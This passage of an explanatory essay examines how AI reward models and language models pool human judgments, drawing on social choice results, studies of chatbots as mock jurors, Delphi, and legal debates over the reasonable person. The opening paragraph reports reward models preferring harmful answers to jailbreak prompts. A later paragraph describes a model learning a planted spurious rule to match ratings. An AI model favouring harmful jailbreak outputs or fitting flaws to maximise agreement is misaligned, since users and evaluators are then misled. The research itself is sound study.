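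The researchers also gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. The version with score levels preferred it 32 percent of the time when the researchers used average scores, but only 13 percent when they judged each answer by the lowest 1 percent of its score distribution. On ordinary questions about helpfulness, the version with score levels was 66 percent accurate, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

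This is good evidence that the method can detect when raters followed different instructions, which would be useful if some had judged "ordinary care" and others "how careful the shop should have been". It is weaker evidence that the method can detect disagreement among raters who answered the same question, because the experiment did not separate the data by rater. The formula also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it cannot represent that the people who favor 15-minute checks also dislike longer gaps. The developer still has to decide how to use the distribution. Judging answers by its bottom 1 percent gives great weight to the people who object most, which may be sensible for bomb recipes but too cautious for floor checks.

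### Preferences that training can reverse

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can give each answer whatever score fits best. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined the simplest case, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features and each rater's ranking also follows from some weighted sum. They asked for two properties:

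- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the model gives it the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum can reproduce, the model reproduces it.

They proved that the standard method can violate both, even when every rater gives a complete ranking. The same is true of any method that minimizes a penalty from a broad family that includes the usual ones. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found a wrong value in the proof, but report that the result still holds after correcting it.

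Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a model could reverse a unanimous preference, using an example with only one rater. Suppose each answer has two features, the number of floor checks and the quality of the floor mats, both measured from a baseline. The rater gives mats a weight of 1 and checks a weight of 0.1.

| Answer | Checks | Mats | Rater's score | Trained model's score (about) |
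|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

Suppose the total size of the model's weights is capped. The answers differ a lot in checks and hardly at all in mats, so the model improves its fit most by putting almost all its weight on checks. It then correctly ranks A first but puts B above C, although the rater prefers C. With several raters, disagreement has the same effect as the cap. Large scores bring heavy penalties whenever another rater chose the opposite answer, so the total weight stays limited, and the model puts it on the large disputed differences.

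Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the standard method can still reverse a unanimous preference when scores come from more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks with one hidden layer. These are worst-case results. For each model size, some set of comparisons causes a reversal, and the proof for polynomials needs more answers as the degree rises. The results don't show how often a large commercial reward model makes such errors.

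Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is also rare in a big rater pool. They focus mainly on training from a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, where each principle is treated as a voter. For a pool of 1,000 raters, the failure to follow majorities matters more.

Ge and colleagues propose building a ranking one place at a time, giving each place to the eligible answer with the most head-to-head majority wins. An answer is eligible if some weighted sum can still produce the ranking once it is added, and if adding it breaks no unanimous preference. This method satisfies both properties, but they present it as a theoretical result and did not test it on ratings. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard method and change the data. They recover Pareto optimality for weighted sums if the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which answers can differ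 and the differences are all equally large, but majority consistency can still fail.

Nasipuri and colleagues did use real rankings. During training, their method lets each answer's score depart a little from the weighted sum. It penalizes both these departures and the preferences that the weighted sum gets wrong. After training, they discard the departures and keep the weighted sum, which can score new answers. They applied the method to data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. Each trial used 500 groups.

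| Preferences that the weighted sum reversed | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The standard method reversed few unanimous preferences but more than a fifth of the divided ones. This suggests the problem is real, at least for simple reward models. But the researchers counted reversals among the same rankings they used for training, so the improvement may be smaller on new statements. With 768 features and only 2,000 statements, a weighted sum can closely fit the particular rankings it was trained on.

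### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this can lower the average value people get from a trained model. In their model of raters, each person has a private value between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula with those values multiplied by a number β. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99 percent of the time. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average value people could get and the average value the trained model gives them, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

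Suppose a shop can make one of many safety improvements. One customer in five is unsteady on stairs, and values a second handrail at 1 and every other improvement at 0. The remaining customers value the handrail at 0 and each of the other improvements at 0.1. With β = 5, the handrail wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the unsteady customers nearly always choose it and the rest are close to indifferent. Its average value is 0.2, while each other improvement averages 0.08. A developer who collects one comparison from each person sees a roughly even split, and cannot tell that the handrail is worth, on average, two and a half times as much as any other improvement.

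Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited comparisons. At β = 1 this is about 1.08, and at β = 5 about 2.5. The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of that number, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original one. Under that restriction, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β when raters compare a very different mix of answers from the one the original model tends to produce.

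An alternative called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible guarantee in both settings. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. In the milk aisle example, it would always choose X, with or without Z, because X beats both others. When majority preferences form a cycle, it picks answers at random with fixed probabilities, which may be acceptable for advice but not for deciding who pays damages.

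Whether distortion counts as a failure depends on what the standard is for. If reasonable care is whatever most people accept, it doesn't matter how strongly they feel. The Hand formula, by contrast, requires knowing the size of the harm. A model trained only on comparisons could learn that most customers prefer brighter lights to a second handrail without learning that a few of them will fall if the second handrail is missing.

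A developer who knows something about the users can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one comparison per person simulated from those ratings. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so learning a single policy for everyone left some group worse off than random choice would have. The method suits coffee and perhaps safety advice, but a court that used it to judge a shop would have to find the same repair time reasonable for one customer and negligent for another.

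### When pooling is harmless

Pooling works well when raters share a standard and differ only by chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' scores vary around each answer's average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. Tired or distracted raters might come close to meeting these conditions. Two camps with opposite opinions about frequent checks don't meet them, because one camp raises the scores that the other lowers.

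The mean also suits estimates of a fact, such as how often customers spill milk, if the raters' errors are random. It doesn't matter if the mean matches nobody's guess, because the raters were all estimating the same number.

A single yes-or-no question raises none of the problems with linked judgments or added options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that handles every pattern of votes, counts voters equally, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Negligence law, however, does not treat the two verdicts alike, because the claimant has to prove a breach. A developer who wanted the pooled judgments to reflect that burden might require more than a bare majority to find a shop in breach.

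For other questions, a developer can test for an artifact of averaging by changing the aggregation rule. In the loose handrail example, 100 raters split between 2, 4 and 24 hours. A shop that repaired the rail within an hour passes whether the developer uses the mean, the median or the most common answer, and a shop that took three days fails. A shop that took six hours passes by the mean but fails by the median.

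## What language models trained on human text and ratings reproduce

Commercial chatbots already pool human judgments, although nobody chose the mean, the median or a majority vote for the purpose. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Suppose 100 people have written about a shop that took six hours to repair a loose handrail, and 60 called it negligent while 40 called it careful. If p is the probability that the model gives to "negligent", training pushes p toward the value that maximizes

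60 × ln(p) + 40 × ln(1 − p),

which is 0.6. A model that fitted the text perfectly would therefore say "negligent" 60 percent of the time. It would have learned the spread of opinion as well as the majority's answer.

Training on ratings then changes that spread. Developers raise the probability of answers that a reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the language model can depart from its earlier behavior. Under the usual method, full training multiplies the odds of "negligent" against "careful" by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference between the two scores and λ sets how heavily developers penalize that departure. If 60 of 100 raters prefer "negligent", the Bradley-Terry formula makes d about 0.405. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 86, and the model produces "negligent" 99 percent of the time, although 40 of the 100 raters prefer "careful".

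Arbel calls the tendency toward common opinions a "majoritarian bent" and thinks it makes models well suited to simulating the reasonable person. This tendency should help them give the typical answer, but as the arithmetic shows, it can also hide how much people disagree.

### Simulated mock jurors

Arbel's experiments are a form of silicon sampling, the use of language models in place of human survey participants. He used up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected nearly 10,000 judgments across three studies. Each session started with no memory of the others, so he could randomly assign sessions to different versions of a vignette, as researchers do with human participants. Because each session included only one version, the model could not adjust its answer to be consistent with its answer to another.

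The model answered without a persona in some sessions and as an invented person in others. One such person was Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leaned Democrat and had an IQ of 102. Arbel counted a human finding as replicated if the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, even if the scores differed, because a 6 out of 10 from a model may not mean the same as a 6 from a person.

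The negligence study replicated Jaeger's first experiment with mock jurors, in which commonness mattered more than cost. Arbel gave the four cases to seven models, first using 99 personas and then without personas. The table shows how much negligence ratings rose on the 21-point scale.

| Change in the case | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent take the precaution, not 10 percent | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
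| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

As a group, the models reproduced the human ordering, and so did six of the seven individually (all but Gemini 2.5 Pro). But both effects were much larger in the models than in people, and cost mattered more relative to commonness. Commonness had about 4.5 times the effect of cost on Jaeger's participants, 2.2 times on the models with personas, and 1.3 times on those without. Personas moved the effect of cost closer to the human figure but the effect of commonness further from it.

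Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that people are also sensitive to cost but Jaeger tested too few to detect it. The second explanation cannot account for most of the gap, because an effect of 4.41 points is well outside the confidence interval from Jaeger's first experiment, and his second experiment, with far larger differences in cost, found almost no effect.

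The ordering impresses Arbel because textbooks teach the opposite one. He infers that the models learned it from how people talk about carelessness in everyday life. That may be right, but the contrast in commonness was sharper than the contrast in cost, and that difference alone could produce the same ordering. Jaeger's second experiment addressed this problem, but Arbel did not replicate it. Jaeger's article, published in 2021, could also have been in the models' training data, and Arbel accepts that he cannot completely rule this out.

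The 5,529 responses Arbel kept from this study do little to settle these doubts because they came from seven models. Running more sessions would measure those models more precisely but add no information about the public.

### A lie about reward points

Arbel's second study repeated an experiment on consent from Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020), which gave 604 people one of three stories about someone who agrees to something after being deceived. In the story Arbel used, a man buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip to Europe, and plans to give the item to charity. Some participants read that the clerk lied about what the item was, and others that the clerk lied about whether the purchase earned points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the man, yet they also thought he had consented more in that version. When given personas, the models showed the same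 pattern on the seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much it mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether he consented: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Whether he consented: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models matched the human direction on each measure. Arbel argues that a model repeating legal doctrine would have shown the opposite pattern, because on the standard legal account, a lie undermines consent more if it matters more to the victim. But Sommers points out that courts have long distinguished deception about the thing itself from deception about a side matter, and that lay intuition roughly follows this distinction. A model could therefore have learned the pattern from judges.

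The models rank the lies as people do by how much they undermine consent, but their ratings of consent differ from people's. When the clerk lied about points, people's average rating was above the midpoint of 4, while the models' was far below it. A judge who relied on the models would wrongly conclude that people tend to think this customer did not consent. Arbel suspects that safety training makes models less likely to find consent after deception, though he did not test this. Personas did not solve the problem, but they reduced the share of sessions that gave the lie about points the maximum score for importance from about 73 percent to 42 percent.

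### The hidden $2.99 fee

The third study examined whose judgments the models resemble. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers described a car buyer, William, who is promised a payment plan without fees by a salesman. William signs the contract without reading it, and it charges $2.99 for every payment. They gave the case to 57 laypeople and to 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools, who rated three statements from 1 to 7.

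| Statement | Laypeople | Legally trained |
|---|---|---|
| A court would make William pay | 5.65 | 4.35 |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 3.51 |
| Making him pay is fair | 3.26 | 2.79 |

All eight of Arbel's models and the legally trained group put the statements in the same order as the laypeople, so we can't tell from the order which group the models resemble. Arbel therefore measured the Euclidean distance between each model's three averages and each group's. The two human groups are about 1.9 points apart. Five models were closer to the laypeople, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more of the eight would be closer to the laypeople 36 percent of the time.

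Personas moved six of the eight models toward the laypeople, typically by about a third of a point on each statement. Whether this is an improvement depends on the task. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers argue that laypeople overestimate the power of fine print, since courts often let deceived customers claim for fraud despite it. In another of their experiments, participants imagined themselves in the buyer's place. When the fine print disclosed the fee, 73 percent said they would pay it, compared with only 15 percent when the contract did not mention it. A model should reproduce this resignation when a regulator is testing a new disclosure, but not when a cheated customer asks it for advice.

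Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that language models can give judges empirical evidence of how the public understands the law. Arbel's replications partly answer this objection, because they compare models with actual study participants. But a judge would want a model mainly for questions that nobody has put to people, and a model's success on one question is a poor guide to its success on the next. For example, Mistral Medium came closest to Jaeger's participants in the negligence study, but it was not the closest in the consent study, and it was nearer to the lawyers on the hidden fee.

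### Twenty-five questions for people and models

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared people's and models' estimates in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 500 people about 25 quantities, 13 from Tobia's study and 12 new ones, such as how many days the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them. About half the participants estimated reasonable amounts and the rest estimated ideal ones. The researchers then asked 26 models for reasonable amounts, putting each question to each model 20 times.

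After correction for the number of tests, the spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 questions, and the whole distribution differed on 23. On 19, one group tended to give higher answers than the other. With about 500 model answers and 230 human answers per question, even modest differences become statistically significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than its significance. A randomly chosen answer from one group exceeded one from the other at least 80 percent of the time on only four questions. The table shows some of the larger gaps, with ties counted as half.

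| Quantity | Human median | Model median | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of immigrant detention | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 79% |
| Months an employer can bar work for competitors | 6 | 12 | 78% |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 66% |
| Percent chance that a polluter will pollute again | 50 | 30 | 29% |
| Percent of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 | 5 | 17% |

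Patel and colleagues conclude that models' answers broadly track people's, and that no typical model answer is wildly different from the human one. This conclusion is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' median answer is nine times as long as the human one. It fits most of the other questions better, although human answers vary so much that a model can easily stay within their range.

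Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering, the models almost always answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied and tended to be higher. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule, but the models may have been recalling an actual rule. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice. The models' median answer on detention, 90 days, also matches the time federal law generally gives the government to deport someone after a final removal order. Patel and colleagues doubt that training data contain the answers to questions about reasonableness, but the data probably do contain the answers to these two. The instructions also told participants to imagine a legal setting, so a model that recalled the law was arguably following them better than people did, even though its answers were a poor guide to lay judgment.

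Models agreed with one another more than people did on 13 of the 22 quantities for which Patel and colleagues list the typical distance from the median. They agreed equally on four and less on five. For immigrant detention, the typical distance was 60 days among the models and 8 among people.

Patel and colleagues also suggest that the models favor governments and corporations, citing the answers in the table among others. But the models set lower limits than people did on a city's fee for a permit to demonstrate, data breaches at a technology company, and cost overruns on a building contract. They acknowledge that they did not choose the questions to test for such a bias. Models may also have better information than most people about how long criminal cases take, which could raise their answers even if they do not favor the government.

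### Which people the models resemble

To find out whose answers the models matched best, Patel and colleagues put all the quantities on a common scale and compared whole patterns of answers. They used cosine similarity, which for two lists of scaled answers a and b is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²)).

Here the result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. The models were slightly closer to men than to women (0.702 against 0.695), to white than to non-white participants (0.702 against 0.686), to people aged 45 or over than to younger people (0.706 against 0.691), and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without (0.706 against 0.687).

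All four gaps are statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but those tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers created simulated participants by repeatedly drawing answers from the real ones, with about 10,000 draws per group, judging by the published figures. Only about 250 real people had estimated reasonable amounts, and fewer than 70 of them were non-white. Drawing more answers from the same people makes any chance difference between them look more certain.

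Demographic groups of human participants differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions. More educated participants gave higher figures for a charity's legal fees, and every model family's answers were closer to theirs. Men gave higher interest rates than women, and the answers of four of the six families were closer to the men's. Men also gave higher prices for a demonstration permit, but no family's answers were reliably closer to those of either sex. Patel and colleagues rightly call the demographic findings preliminary.

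The design limits the other conclusions too. The prompts left out the urgency of the landlord's repairs and the immigrant's circumstances. The researchers also told the models to answer without any reasoning, and a model that can write out its thinking might weigh considerations it would otherwise miss. Twenty answers per question is a small sample for estimating the spread of one model's answers, and all 26 models date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers did not ask the models for average or ideal amounts, so the results don't show whether the models' reasonable amounts fall between the two, as people's usually do.

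Arbel tested general-purpose chatbots, and so did Patel and colleagues. No developer had trained these chatbots specifically on ratings of reasonableness, so their failures do not show that such training would fail.

### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave moral judgments on everyday situations. Users could type in a situation, ask a yes-or-no question, or have Delphi compare two actions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million judgments from earlier datasets, nearly all supplied by crowdworkers. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi's developers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model and trained it on common-sense questions before adding the moral judgments.

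Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that a model trained this way can only imitate the people who supplied the judgments. They assume that Delphi learned by maximizing the probability of the recorded judgments, as in the handrail example. If the training worked perfectly, Delphi's answers to a new situation would have the same distribution as the results of polling that population. The training does not reward answers that are better than those the population would give.

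Delphi's judgments were also of different kinds. It called drinking soy milk bad for someone allergic to soy, which is health advice but hardly a moral judgment. It also told Mormons not to drink coffee, which depends on a religious rule. A model trained to judge reasonableness would have the same problem if some raters judged whether a shop was negligent and others judged whether it was unwise. Talat and colleagues add that, as far as the records show, the people who labeled the source datasets were mostly white and American.

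Delphi's developers presented it as a description of people's moral judgments. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that tells a user "you shouldn't" is giving a prescription, whatever its developers intended. Different wording would address part of this problem, since "most American raters would disapprove" reports an opinion that a user can disagree with. But users may still treat such a report as advice. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) notes that millions of people already use chatbots to help them decide things.

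A moral system built from diverse, conflicting judgments need not contradict itself, although Talat and colleagues argue that it would. A jury can hear conflicting witnesses and still reach consistent findings, and whether a model can do the same depends on how it combines the judgments. Talat and colleagues argue more persuasively that people revise their morals by arguing and dissenting, a process that an average of past opinions leaves out. For instance, opinions about sexual harassment have changed, and a model fitted to the old ratings would not have contributed to the argument that changed them.

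Consistent judgments can still be unreasonable. In an example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. These answers are consistent with a single spending limit, but that limit would be somewhere between $15 million and $15 billion, which is far too high.

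*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* examines which moral theory Delphi's answers fit, rather than how often they match people's. It explains that easy comparisons can't show this. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong regardless, would both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. They disagree about whether killing one person to save four is acceptable, so only cases like that can distinguish them. Similarly, a vignette about a shop that fell short of both common practice and the ideal can't show whether a model follows the statistical or the prescriptive view.

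### GPT-4o as an appeal judge

A model can also differ from human judges because it follows the law more closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, while GPT-4o, like students in the same experiment, responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to act more like the judges, but none worked.

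GPT-4o failed to predict real judges' decisions, but it arguably applied the law as courts officially describe it better than the judges did, because precedent is a legal reason and the defendant's likability usually is not. Scoring it on agreement with the judges would count this difference as an error. However, GPT-4o may have reproduced what law students learn to write, and so have been imitating a different group of people. The experiment cannot show whether it had a standard of its own.

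### Testing for a standard

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025 and found that researchers mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Arbel cites a study in which models' moral judgments had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. But if the scenarios range from harmless to terrible, a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the general order right, even if it misjudges every case that would reach a court.

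Another simple test is to reword a case without changing anything relevant. A researcher could reorder the facts about the milk aisle, or write "the store failed to inspect for 40 minutes" as "40 minutes passed between inspections". They should also repeat each wording many times, because a model's answers vary by chance even when the wording stays the same. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 phrasings each and got very different answers. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that judges should not yet use language models to interpret legal texts, and reliability is one of their main reasons. Human raters should take the same test, since jurors might also do badly on it.

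A model that always answered "24 hours" would pass the rewording test, so the researcher must also change facts that matter. A landlord with a burst pipe needs to enter at once, while one who wants to repaint a bedroom can wait for days. A model that answers "24 hours" in both cases has learned a rule, but one that requires less notice for the burst pipe than for the repainting has learned at least some of the reasons for the rule. The test works best on cases that raters have never judged, because a model could have memorized the familiar exceptions.

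The hidden fee could be used to test whether a model can separate common opinion from its own answer. The researcher would ask, in separate sessions, "Would most people expect a court to make William pay?" and "Would a court make him pay?" A model that only predicts lay judgment will probably give the same answer to both. A model that answers "yes" and then "probably not" has at least distinguished what people believe from what is true. But it could have learned the second answer from lawyers, so this is weak evidence that it inferred the correction from lay judgments.

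Correcting an error that raters are known to share, such as hindsight bias, is harder and more revealing. Suppose raters judge a shop more harshly when the vignette mentions a fall, although they also agree that it is fair to judge a shopkeeper only by what he could have known beforehand. A model trained to predict their verdicts will learn the same bias, whereas a model with a coherent standard will follow the general judgment and give the same verdict whether or not the vignette mentions a fall. The researcher can then show the raters both versions together to see whether most of them withdraw the harsher verdict.

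Language models are trained on many discussions of hindsight, however, so a researcher might prefer to plant an error that no text discusses. She could change one in ten ratings so that shops with green signs escape blame, but keep the raters' statements that a sign's color is irrelevant. A model that ignored color and judged exactly as the raters did would match only 90 percent of the resulting set of ratings. A model that had learned to excuse shops with green signs could match all of them, and a developer who compared the two models only by how often they matched the ratings would choose it.

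## Whose judgments should count

All of these tests start from ratings, and other raters might have given different ones. A developer who wants a model to learn how often a reasonable shop checks its milk aisle could ask a cross-section of the public, the customers who might fall, the managers of other shops, safety engineers, or people who answer an online advertisement.

The case for a cross-section is that everyone has to live by the standard, so everyone should have a say in it. American courts recruit jurors on a similar principle. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the Supreme Court required courts to draw criminal juries from a source that fairly represents the community, though no single jury has to mirror it (Lee, 2018, *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation*). Customers have a stronger claim than the general public if people should decide how much danger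 others may expose them to. But they may ask for too many checks if they forget that shops pass the cost on in higher prices.

Managers know what a check costs and what else the staff have to do. The law also partly supports asking them, because it compares the defendant with a careful person in the same circumstances. But they would be setting the limits of their own liability, as Provincetown's shipowners would have done.

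Engineers may know best how often milk gets spilled and how many falls an extra check prevents, but they can't work out from that how much a torn ligament should count. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a case about a drug's side effects, the US government argued that jury verdicts second-guessed the Food and Drug Administration's expert judgment of drug safety. Solomon doubts that jurors are experts in social norms, and proposes presumptive rules based on statutes and regulations, custom and the market. These sources also rest on people's judgments, since regulations reflect the views of officials, custom reflects the views of the trade, and the market reflects the views of buyers and insurers.

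Raters whom a company hires online have no comparable claim to have their judgments count. The company picks them because they are available and accept its pay rates, so their views might match the public's only by luck.

### What jurors are for

Lee asks whether a juror should answer a moral question according to her own view or the community's when the two differ. One of his examples comes from Texas, where a parent may use force on a child if he reasonably believes it necessary for discipline. Two jurors agree about everything a father did but disagree about whether his belief was reasonable. One thinks it was, as most people in the community would, while the other holds a minority view of corporal punishment and thinks it was not.

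People often describe jurors in ways that suggest they should follow the community. In death-penalty cases, the Supreme Court has called the jury's verdict an expression of "the conscience of the community". Some writers call jurors the community's representatives, or its fiduciaries, who must act in someone else's interest.

Lee rejects all three descriptions as guides for the juror. Nobody elects jurors, and they don't have to answer to the public for their votes. A jury can represent a community by resembling it, but it might do that best if each member gave her own opinion. The fiduciary's duty is also unclear, because what is good for people may differ from what they want. For example, a public eager to convict a hated defendant still has an interest in fair trials.

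Two better arguments for following the community are that it seems unfair to punish people under a standard they could not have known, and unfair to demand more than ordinary people can manage. Lee replies that people are owed fair warning, but not the fullest possible, and that vague wording can usefully encourage them to stay well clear of doubtful conduct. Each juror can also decide for herself how much the law may fairly demand.

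Like Gardner, Lee thinks jurors should answer for themselves. He contrasts them with contestants on the game show *Family Feud*, who must guess what a survey found. The public has never considered this father and this child, so a juror who tried to report its opinion would be guessing.

For ratings, this supports asking "Was 40 minutes too long?" rather than "Would most people call it too long?" People also tend to misjudge others' opinions, as Solan and colleagues found with judges and laypeople. Lee's point about guesswork is weaker against a developer, though, because a developer can learn what the community thinks by asking a thousand people for their own judgments of the case and counting the answers.

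Who the raters are matters more if they speak only for themselves. Two well-informed people who disagree with each other should still give the same answer when asked what the majority thinks. They will give different answers when asked for their own opinions, so the developer's choice of raters directly affects the result.

### The people who bear the risk

Hall (2017), in *The Democratic Standard Of Care In Tort Law*, argues most directly for asking the people at risk. He thinks it is unjust that the usual jury instruction lets two conscientious juries treat identical conduct differently, and lets either impose its own idea of prudence without considering anyone else's. He would set the standard for each kind of act by the values of the people it affects locally, using majority rule within constitutional limits.

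He illustrates the problem with a town whose residents disagree about talking on the phone while driving. One group thinks a prudent person would never do it, a second thinks a prudent person would do it in most situations, and a third thinks a prudent person would do it only when the risk is low, such as on nearly empty roads. A jury drawn entirely from the first group would find a driver negligent, while a jury drawn entirely from the second would clear another driver who did the same thing.

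Suppose each group makes up a third of the town. The first and third groups together outvote the second to forbid phoning on busy roads, and the second and third outvote the first to permit it on empty ones. The town therefore adopts the third group's view, although only a third of its people hold it. This compromise is sensible and treats the two drivers alike. But if the first group grew to 51 percent, it could ban phoning everywhere, and the other 49 percent would have as little influence as they had with the hostile jury.

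Majority rule also requires deciding who counts as affected. Pedestrians bear some of the risk when drivers use their phones, and so do commuters who live elsewhere. Drivers bear risk from other drivers too, but also want to use their own phones. A developer would leave out the commuters by polling only registered residents, and many pedestrians by polling only license holders.

Hall recommends experiments comparing juries with other ways of applying his theory, and he does not claim that juries are the best. The alternatives could include surveys or models trained on local ratings. A single national model would fit his theory badly unless its standard varied from place to place.

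### Whose outlook the reasonable person has

The people at risk may also need protection from a majority that does not share their experience. In *Rethinking the Reasonable Person*, Mayo Moran argues that equating "reasonable" with "ordinary" makes widely shared mistakes part of the law. She objects on egalitarian grounds, because a standard that looks neutral can hold some people to terms that others set.

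The example legal scholars cite most often is *People v. Goetz* (1986). Bernhard Goetz, who was white, shot and wounded four young Black men on a New York subway train after one or two of them approached him and asked for $5. His claim of self-defense depended on whether he reasonably believed he was in danger of deadly force. If a reasonable person is just an ordinary one, and ordinary passengers were prejudiced against young Black men, then the prejudice would help excuse the shooting. Jody Armour, one of the scholars Lee discusses, replies that failing to overcome one's racism is blameworthy when it endangers someone else, even if that failure is typical.

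Critics of the reasonable-person standard in harassment law made a related argument. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court in California adopted the perspective of a reasonable woman because it thought a standard that ignored sex would tend to reflect men's outlook. But two years later, the Supreme Court referred to a reasonable person in *Harris v. Forklift Systems*.

One reply to the critics is that giving each group its own standard leaves no common one. If women get their own reasonable person, older women or Black women can ask for one too, and this might end in the individual measure that Tindal rejected in *Vaughan*. The reasonable-woman standard helps someone complaining of harassment, but tailoring can also help the wrong party, as a "reasonable frightened passenger" standard would have helped Goetz.

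This reply is convincing about values but less so about circumstances. The same standard can require a shop whose customers are mostly frail to check its floors more often than other shops. Likewise, raters can consider what a supervisor's remark would mean to a woman who depends on him for her job without applying a separate standard for women. A developer can put such facts in the vignette and ask people who have been in that position what is missing.

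Recruiting a more balanced pool helps when one group has outvoted another, but not when both groups share a prejudice, such as the double standard about children's play.

### Choosing the weights

Even a developer who has recruited every relevant group has to decide how much each should count. Suppose 70 percent of a rater pool are customers, who say that a shop may leave its milk aisle unchecked for at most 10 minutes. The other 30 percent are shop workers, who say 30 minutes. If s is the weight on the workers' answer, the mean is

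(1 − s) × 10 + s × 30 = 10 + 20s.

Whoever chooses s can therefore set the limit anywhere from 10 to 30 minutes. The table lists four ways to choose s, with invented figures for the town's population and the falls in the aisle.

| Basis for the weights | Customers | Workers | Mean limit | Median limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts equally | 70% | 30% | 16 | 10 |
| Both groups count equally | 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
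| Share of the town's population | 95% | 5% | 11 | 10 |
| Share of the falls | 40% | 60% | 22 | 30 |

The mean rises by 0.2 minutes for every percentage point of weight that moves to the workers. The median is 10 minutes when the workers have less than half the weight, 20 when they have exactly half (by the midpoint convention), and 30 when they have more. A shop that checks every 18 minutes is negligent under the first basis and careful under the second, whether the developer uses the mean or the median.

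Statistics can help once someone has chosen a purpose. If the purpose is to estimate the town's average opinion, the pool contains too many workers, and weighting by population corrects this. But statistics can't show that the town's average opinion is the right standard. Someone who thinks the people who get hurt should decide would use the last row instead.

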